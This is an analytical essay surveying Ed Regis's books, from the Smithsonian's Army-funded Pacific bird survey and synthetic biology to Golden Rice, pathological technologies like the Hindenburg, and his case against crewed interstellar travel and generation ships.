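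Reviewers' most common complaint was about ethics. Naftali wanted to know what had motivated the scientists, and Danchin wrote that Regis never raised the question of their responsibility. Tucker thought Regis had grown too close to the men he interviewed, whom Regis described "as kindly and gentle a group as you could hope to find anywhere". As a former teacher of ethics, Regis was well placed to ask the more interesting question of how people who may well have been kind came to do this work. Tucker also regretted that the book has no endnotes, so historians cannot easily check its discoveries.

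Regis returned to the subject in *Science, Secrecy, and the Smithsonian* (2023), which is about scientists who said they had nothing to do with weapons. In the 1960s the Smithsonian Institution surveyed the wildlife of the central Pacific. Over about six years, its staff banded 1.8 million birds and took blood samples. The survey covered 48 islands according to the publisher's description, or more than 200 according to the historian Billy Griffiths in Australian Book Review's *Birds as bioweapons* (2023). The Army's germ warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick, which wanted to find remote test sites, paid for the work.

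Critics called this a Faustian bargain that made the Smithsonian complicit in biological warfare. Whether that is fair depends largely on what its scientists knew. When the press uncovered the link in 1969, the Smithsonian denied knowing of any connection with weapons research. Gup (1985), an investigation for the *Washington Post Magazine*, found evidence to the contrary in the Smithsonian's own archives. The contract's link with Fort Detrick was secret from the start. Philip Humphrey, who led the survey, told Gup that he had known the military was planning tests and wanted to find out whether they would be safe. Field workers knew much less. One supervisor advised telling them only that the military was interested in the region's ecology, adding that "military and ecology are both nice vague terms". He also complained that "this cloak and dagger business is not for me", and had begun burning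 project notes.

Humphrey defended the work by separating basic ecology from whatever the Army did with it. That defence is stronger for a scientist whose published results somebody later misuses than for one who knows why his sponsor wants them. A more plausible defence is that the survey made the tests safer by showing whether birds might carry infection to inhabited islands. Regis takes this view, calling the survey "an exercise in due diligence". But as Griffiths notes, the Army held its first trials long before the team had enough data to establish where the birds went.

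Griffiths valued Regis's interviews with the survey's scientists, most of them from 1998 and 1999, but thought him naïve about the military and too ready to dismiss the scandal as a "nine-day wonder". The scandal had a longer effect at the Smithsonian, which wrote a ban on classified work into its contracts after 1970. In his 2001 academic study *Strictly for the Birds*, MacLeod had been more severe, calling the affair a "highly problematic mésalliance between science and secrecy" while granting that the survey's reports were of great value to science. The seabird biologist Mark Rauzon thought Regis had done marine scientists "a great service". Griffiths's and Rauzon's judgments are compatible, since Regis can have recovered the history and still have been too lenient with its participants.

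### Defining and redesigning life

*What Is Life?* (2008) takes its title from a 1944 book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, and its question is closer to philosophy, Regis's old profession. Biologists were trying to build living cells from chemicals, and they couldn't tell whether they had succeeded without some idea of what "living" meant.

Regis considers reproduction, evolution and metabolism as possible defining features of life. Mules are sterile but alive, so an organism need not reproduce. Nor must it contribute to evolution, since a creature without offspring does not. But every organism needs metabolism, the process by which it takes in materials, breaks them down and uses them to power and rebuild itself. Regis therefore defines life as "an embodied metabolism", which he calls "at least as adequate as any other definition" so far, according to The Christian Science Monitor's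 *What Is Life?*. His definition does not include DNA. Contrary Magazine's *A Good Question Remains Unanswered* quotes him as saying that DNA is no more necessary to life than driving on the right is to driving.

Carl Sagan had objected that if metabolism defined life, a car would count as alive, because it takes in fuel, moves and gives off waste. Regis can answer that a cell uses its food to rebuild itself, which a car does not do with petrol. Frozen embryos are a harder case for him, because their metabolism has almost stopped, yet doctors can thaw them and some grow into children. He could say that they are not alive while frozen, or that a metabolism able to restart is enough. The second answer seems better, but it defines life by what something can do rather than what it is doing.

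The definition also excludes the artificial life programs that Regis had written about sympathetically in 1990, because they have no bodies to maintain. *Publishers Weekly* complained that *What Is Life?* "never quite finds its focus" and does not answer the question in its title. In a *Nature* review reprinted by Powell's, the chemist Steven Benner wrote that the book was a good place for a lay reader to start.

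Regis expected made-to-order cells to produce drugs and clean up waste. He took these hopes much further in *Regenesis* (2012), written with the Harvard geneticist George Church. Hachette Book Group lists Regis as co-author but does not say who wrote what. Many of the proposals came from research in Church's laboratory, so the scientific programme is presumably his.

The book is about synthetic biology, which involves designing and building new genes, cells and organisms. Church and Regis want microbes that make fuel and plastics, the return of extinct animals such as the mammoth, and cells that no virus can infect. The last idea relies on redundancy in the genetic code. Cells read genes in three-letter words, and several words can have the same meaning. Engineers could replace one word with a synonym throughout a cell's genome, then remove the machinery that reads the old word. The cell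 would still work, but it could no longer make the proteins of a virus that used the old word. Church and Regis imagine eventually doing this for human beings.

Church also stored a draft of the book in DNA, an experiment he reported with Yuan Gao and Sriram Kosuri in *Next-Generation Digital Information Storage in DNA* (2012). The file contained about 53,000 words, 11 pictures and a small computer program. They used the chemical letters A and C for 0, and G and T for 1, and split the file among nearly 55,000 short strands, each with an address giving its place in the file. When they read the strands back, they found ten wrong bits out of more than five million.

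A passage about Neanderthals got much more attention. The book suggests that scientists could edit a human cell step by step until it had a Neanderthal genome, and that the surrogate mother might be a chimpanzee or "an extremely adventurous female human". After Church discussed this with *Der Spiegel* in January 2013, newspapers reported that he was looking for a volunteer. He denied this and said he wanted people to discuss the possibility before it became practical. The headlines were wrong, but the passage's wording made the mistake easy to make. The book also covers how to make a Neanderthal in much more detail than what sort of life the child would have.

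*Regenesis* (2012) also discusses a proposal that now looks more dangerous, the creation of mirror-image organisms. Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, as gloves do, and organisms use only one form of each. Mirror-image organisms would be built from the opposite forms. Ordinary viruses could not infect them, which made them attractive to industry. In December 2024, however, Church and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might also escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. Mainly for this reason, they recommended that nobody create such bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away, which leaves time to stop.

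### Golden Rice and the cost of caution

Regis's next book on genetic engineering, *Golden Rice* (2019), is about a much more modest change to an organism. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer altered rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children in poor countries every year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The inventors announced their rice in 2000, but nearly two decades later no farmer was growing it commercially.

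Greenpeace had campaigned against the rice throughout, and many supporters of the crop blamed Greenpeace for the delay. Regis criticises the campaign but assigns more of the blame to regulation, especially rules that follow the precautionary principle, under which a government may restrict something before anyone has proved it harmful. He argues in effect that regulators will be held responsible for approving a dangerous crop but not for delaying a useful one, although children may go blind in the meantime. His complaint about swine flu was the opposite, that officials had acted too fast, but in both cases he wants officials to consider the harm their caution can do.

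In 2016 the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover had argued instead that the rice was late because it was not ready. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, and a later one yielded less in field trials than the varieties farmers already grew, which gave them little reason to plant it. Regulators did not cause those problems, but regulation can make such setbacks more expensive. Approval usually covers one particular insertion of new genes, so breeders who choose a poor one have to start again with another.

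The Philippines approved commercial growing of golden rice in 2021, two years after Regis's book came out. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit at the request of a group that included Greenpeace and the farmers' network MASIPAG. The court cited the lack of scientific agreement on safety. Regulators in Bangladesh had still not decided on the developers' 2017 application. The Philippine ruling supports Regis's complaint about precautionary law, but it makes his view that regulation was a bigger obstacle than activism harder to defend, because the activists won by using that law.

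## His case against oversized technology and star travel

Before criticizing officials in *Golden Rice* for fearing a useful technology too much, Regis wrote *Monsters* (2015), about engineers who were not wary enough of dangerous ones. Most of the book is about the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that burned at Lakehurst, New Jersey, in May 1937. Regis treats the ship as the model of a pathological technology, which he described in *Q&A with Ed Regis* (Kalb, 2016) as "a triumph of emotional infatuation over reason".

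Regis gives four signs of a pathological technology: the project is gigantic in its size or effects, its backers have fallen in love with it, they play down its risks, and its cost is far out of proportion to its benefits. Open Letters Monthly's *Book Review* quotes his warning that these are only "diagnostic indicators". He compares them to the symptoms of a heart attack, which can appear in a healthy person but would be foolish to ignore.

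### The Hindenburg, Plowshare and Apollo

The *Hindenburg* was 245 metres long, more than three times the length of a Boeing 747, and held more than seven million cubic feet of hydrogen, yet it carried at most 72 passengers. Regis (2015) writes in *Monsters* that accidental fires had already destroyed 21 hydrogen airships. Britain's air minister had called the R 101 "safe as a house" before it crashed and burned in 1930 with him on board. Something like infatuation seems necessary to explain why, even after the *Hindenburg* burned at Lakehurst, the Zeppelin company filled a second ship of the same size with hydrogen and flew it thirty times, often under a captain whom the fire had scarred for life.

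A reviewer for the website Fourmilab agreed with Regis about airships but thought he overemphasized the danger of hydrogen. Before Lakehurst, no one had been injured on a commercial passenger flight in a hydrogen airship, which makes the passengers' choice to fly seem less foolish. The US Navy used helium, which does not burn, and still lost four of its five rigid airships to storms and structural failure. An airship strong enough for any weather would have been too heavy to fly.

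Regis's main later example is Project Plowshare, an American programme that began in 1957 and aimed to dig harbours and canals with nuclear bombs. Its champion, the physicist Edward Teller, wanted to start with six bombs at Cape Thompson in Alaska, which would create a harbour "in a matter of milliseconds". A new canal across Panama would have taken from 260 to more than 700 bombs. Teller expected the rock to trap all but 10 or 20% of the radioactive by-products, but even a tenth of the by-products from several hundred explosions would have been a great deal of fallout, and anyone could have worked this out before the first test.

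The Fourmilab reviewer saw nothing pathological in Plowshare. In the reviewer's account, scientists tested an idea with 26 explosions, found the radiation unacceptable and the results unpromising, and the government stopped the programme. That fairly describes how Plowshare ended, but it doesn't answer Regis's charge that its backers were fooling themselves at the start. The ending does suggest that infatuated scientists are less dangerous when someone else controls the budget.

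Apollo is a good test of the four signs because it was huge, very expensive and successful. Regis (2015), in *Interstellar Travel as Delusional Fantasy*, an excerpt from the book, gives two reasons why it was not pathological. Its benefits justified the cost, since it proved that people could travel to other worlds, and its risks were too obvious to hide. President Kennedy told Congress that no project would be so difficult.

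Neither reason would have helped much in 1961. Nobody could count proof that the trip was possible as a benefit until somebody had made the trip, and if every landing had failed, the same money would have bought no proof. Regis also values Apollo as a first step towards Mars, though he advised newspaper readers that same month against moving there. He calls the zeppelin's risks "obvious" too, yet people ignored them.

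So comparing costs with benefits works mostly in hindsight. Size and enthusiasm are visible early, but they don't identify a bad project, since Apollo had plenty of both. The most useful early sign is that backers play down the risks, because an outsider can check their claims against the accident record or simple arithmetic. Such backers deserve distrust, though their project can still succeed. Regis could not decide about the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, each of which seemed to exist mainly to justify the other.

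Reviewers objected most to his inclusion of the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometre particle accelerator in Texas that Congress cancelled in 1993. Regis took a physicist's remark that the work was "primarily spiritual" as a sign of excessive emotion. Open Letters Monthly replied that physicists may use figurative language like anybody else, and said it wished the book "had stayed in Lakehurst". Fourmilab said the collider was no more dangerous than any large building site, so its backers had little risk to play down. Physicists later found the Higgs boson with Europe's smaller collider, which suggests that the physics was worth doing, whatever the budget.

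Fourmilab's reviewer concluded that people can recognise pathological technologies only in retrospect. The reviewer, who rejects mainstream climate science, then suggested wind and solar power as candidates. This choice points to another weakness in the idea, since anyone who sees little benefit in a project will find its supporters strangely emotional and can then call it pathological.

### The argument of *Starbound*

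About two weeks after *Monsters* appeared, Regis (2015) published *Let's not move to Mars*, which opened with the hydrogen zeppelins and called the German enthusiasm for them "a reckless infatuation". Somebody replied with a parody, *Let's Not Sail West*, whose title suggests that people could have made the same argument against crossing the Atlantic. But the sailors who crossed it found air, water, food and other people on the far side.

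He was harshest about voyages to the stars, which he called "a pathological technology for the ages". Regis (2025) examines them at length in *Starbound*. The first problem is distance. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, is 4.24 light years away, or about 40 trillion kilometres. Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres a second, and at that speed the trip would take roughly 75,000 years.

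To arrive within a human lifetime, a ship would have to travel about a thousand times faster, which chemical rockets cannot do. A rocket's top speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its fuelled mass to its empty mass. The best chemical rockets have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, so to reach a tenth of the speed of light, that ratio would have to be a number with about 2,900 digits. In an earlier Edge essay, *Being Told That Our Destiny Is Among The Stars*, Regis wrote that the fuel would weigh as much as Jupiter. That is far too low, since all the matter in the observable universe would not be enough, but correcting the figure strengthens his case against chemical fuel.

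Other designs try to get round this limit. In *Three Icons of Star Travel* (2024), a chapter of the book that Cambridge put online a month before the printed edition, Regis considers and rejects three famous ones:

- The Bernal sphere, which the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal described in 1929, is a hollow shell ten miles across, made from asteroids, with twenty or thirty thousand people living inside. Regis says that nobody took it seriously. But in *Monsters* he had noted that the anthropologist Cameron Smith was calling a similar "space ark" inevitable in 2013. His better objection, also from *Monsters*, is that neither man gave any reason to think such a ship was possible.
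- The Bussard ramjet would carry no fuel for the main voyage. It would scoop up the thin hydrogen between the stars and fuse it. Regis says it would not work as intended. The usual objections are that ordinary hydrogen fuses far too slowly and that the scoop could slow the ship more than the engine pushed it.
- Project Daedalus was a British design of the 1970s for a two-stage fusion rocket. Regis rejects it because nobody has a working fusion engine. He adds in *The Odds* (2024), the last chapter, that its designers never meant it to carry passengers.

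Fusion would help a great deal if it worked. With an exhaust speed of 10,000 kilometres a second, a rocket could reach a tenth of light speed if its starting weight were about 20 times its empty weight, or 400 times if it also had to stop. Regis grants in *Hail Mary Propulsion Systems, Inc* (2024) that fusion is the "least implausible" drive and that people are developing it. He is more skeptical of molecular nanotechnology, the subject of his 1995 book. He describes a 1996 plan to use it for a space colony 4,610 kilometres long, but says the technology does not exist and may never exist.

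Even with a good engine, the travellers would need somewhere to go. In *Where To?*, Regis (2024) argues that people evolved to live on Earth and could settle only a planet very like it. The travellers would also have to survive collisions on the way. Space debris forced NASA to replace more than 100 shuttle windows, and a starship would hit things much faster. In the Edge essay, Regis greatly exaggerates when he compares hitting a grain of salt at high speed to meeting an H-bomb. At a tenth of light speed, a typical grain would carry about as much energy as six or seven kilograms of TNT. At 99% of light speed it would carry as much as about eight tonnes, while a hydrogen bomb typically releases the energy of hundreds of thousands of tonnes. Still, even the slower impact could do serious damage, and a ship might hit many grains.

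The dangers inside the ship include radiation, epidemics, failures of the air and water systems, boredom, mutiny and religious fanaticism. Regis admits in the *Monsters* excerpt that estimating conditions on board is "essentially an exercise in guesswork", because nobody knows how big the ship would be or how many people it would carry. Yet he concludes that the crew would be far more likely to die than survive. He is right that the risks add up. If a ship faced twenty independent dangers and had a 95% chance of surviving each, its chance of surviving them all would be only 36%. These figures are hypothetical, however, and Regis has no real ones.

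Regis also objects to the cost in *The Fate of the Crew* (2024). He says the project would need unprecedented funding, and on a voyage of many generations nobody who paid for the ship would live to see it arrive. This objection is weaker than he thinks, since people often pay for things that only their descendants will enjoy, though they usually have some reason to expect that their descendants will get them.

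Regis finally asks why anyone should travel to the stars. He considers the claims that people are obliged to explore space to gain resources, guard against asteroids and outlive the Sun, and answers that these aims give practical reasons to go but no obligation. Gewirth's critics had found much the same gap between practical reasons and obligation in his argument for rights. But saving the human race is a very good practical reason, so Regis cannot dismiss it just by denying that it is a duty. He does better in his Edge essay, where he observes that the Moon and Mars are much more likely places for a second home. Deflecting an asteroid also does not require a starship, and the Sun will last for billions of years.

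Reviewers mostly accepted the case. Among the reviews that Cambridge University Press quotes for *Starbound*, Ernest Davis in *SIAM News* found it convincing, and Richard Dunn in the *Times Literary Supplement* wrote that Regis meant to let readers decide but that "there's no doubt where he has landed". According to *Library Journal*, Regis presents the limits as his own perceptions and does not claim to have proved star travel impossible. That is more modest than his Edge essay, in which he hoped star travel would remain science fiction forever.

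### Children who never chose the voyage

Regis once saw the morality of such a voyage very differently. His 1982 prize essay, "The Moral Status of Multigenerational Interstellar Exploration", considered ships on which many generations would live and die before arrival. It was published in 1985 in the collection *Interstellar Migration and the Human Experience*, and Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Interstellar Journeying* (2008) quotes its conclusion. Regis agreed that the planners would commit people to conditions they had not chosen, but said that this "necessarily happens" on Earth too, because no child consents to where or when it is born. He found no basic moral difference between raising children on a ship and raising them on Earth. He described the ship as a "microplanet" whose people could govern themselves and use it well or badly.

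This shows that a lack of consent is not enough to make the launch wrong, because otherwise having any child would be wrong. But the launch could still be wrong for other reasons, just as parents who raised a child in a locked house could not excuse themselves by saying that no child chooses its home.

Several later writers pressed this point. *Is Travel to Another Star an Immoral Enterprise?* (2016) quotes the philosopher Neil Levy, who compared the ship with an Amish community. Some people worry that an Amish upbringing denies children an open future, meaning a real choice among different lives. Levy said they should worry much more about the ship, because its passengers, unlike Amish adults, can't leave. The post counters that settlers in America also took their children into danger without asking them. Those children, however, could move elsewhere when they grew up.

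Schwartz (2018), in *Worldship Ethics*, set more exact conditions, arguing that a mission risks exploiting the people born on board and should not launch unless they would have freedom in education, work and reproduction. A small ship could hardly offer all of that. It would need enough engineers and farmers in every generation and a fairly stable population, so its leaders would always have a reason to assign jobs and limit births. Umbrello and Balistreri, in *Human Enhancement and Reproductive Ethics on Generation Ships*, are closer to Regis's earlier thinking, since they hold that the same principle applies to having children on a ship and on Earth.

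In *The Moral Status of the Trip* (2024), Regis doubts that anyone could justify the launch, citing the likelihood of a catastrophe, the immense cost and the lack of any benefit to the people who paid. This doesn't contradict his 1985 argument about consent, and he seems to have changed his mind more about the facts than about the ethics. That argument compared the ship with Earth, and the comparison fails if the ship will probably kill everyone on it.

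But his attitude to life on board also changed. In 1985 he treated human failings as something the ship and Earth had in common. By 2015 he was writing that people would take all their conflicts with them into an "inescapable pressure-cooker". This is close to Levy's complaint and hard to reconcile with the view that a ship is morally just like a small planet.

### The people still planning to go

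Supporters of star travel have long replied that no law of nature forbids it. Les Shepherd, an early British advocate, saw no fundamental reason why human communities should not reach nearby stars, even if many generations died on the way, according to Centauri Dreams' *A Pioneering Interstellar Text* (2010). Centauri Dreams similarly defends Daedalus by arguing that nothing in physics would stop it from working if engineers mastered fusion propulsion. In 1990 that argument would have been enough for Regis to include a scheme in *Great Mambo Chicken*. He now wants a proven design, which is a sensible demand from someone funding the ship but a hard one for early researchers to meet. By 2016 he had also become stricter about cryonics, telling Kalb, "It's just not going to work."

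Advocates of star travel also have doubts. Centauri Dreams' *Generation Ships and their Consequences* (2025) discusses Chrysalis, a design from a recent contest, whose planners wanted several generations of future crew to live in isolation in Antarctica first to make sure they were suitable. Alex Tolley, a participant in the discussion, called this very unethical. He preferred to test the ship in orbit near home, where outsiders could rescue the people on board. Alternatively, a space colony that had already lasted a long time might vote to leave, and anyone who disagreed could stay behind. The first generation would then have consented to the trip, though their grandchildren would not have. Tolley also wondered whether crewed starships made much sense, and the discussion ended with the question of whether machine intelligences would go instead.

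Uncrewed probes avoid most of Regis's objections. With nobody on board, there are no children to consider, no risk of mutiny and no need for a habitable planet. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *Interstellar Travel*, calculates that a probe could reach Proxima Centauri in 50 years at 8.5% of the speed of light, about 1,500 times as fast as Voyager 1. He suggests fusion rockets or a light sail pushed by a powerful laser. Because the laser would not be on board, the sail-driven probe would not have to carry its own fuel. Neither system exists, and the probe would also have to survive collisions, steer itself and send data across more than four light years. But engineers could work towards such a probe through slower missions to the outer solar system, each of which would be useful even if no later one flew.

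Some of the people who paid for such a probe might live to see its results, so Regis could not say that it benefited none of them. He could still ask whether the results would be worth the price, a question Bailer-Jones leaves to others.
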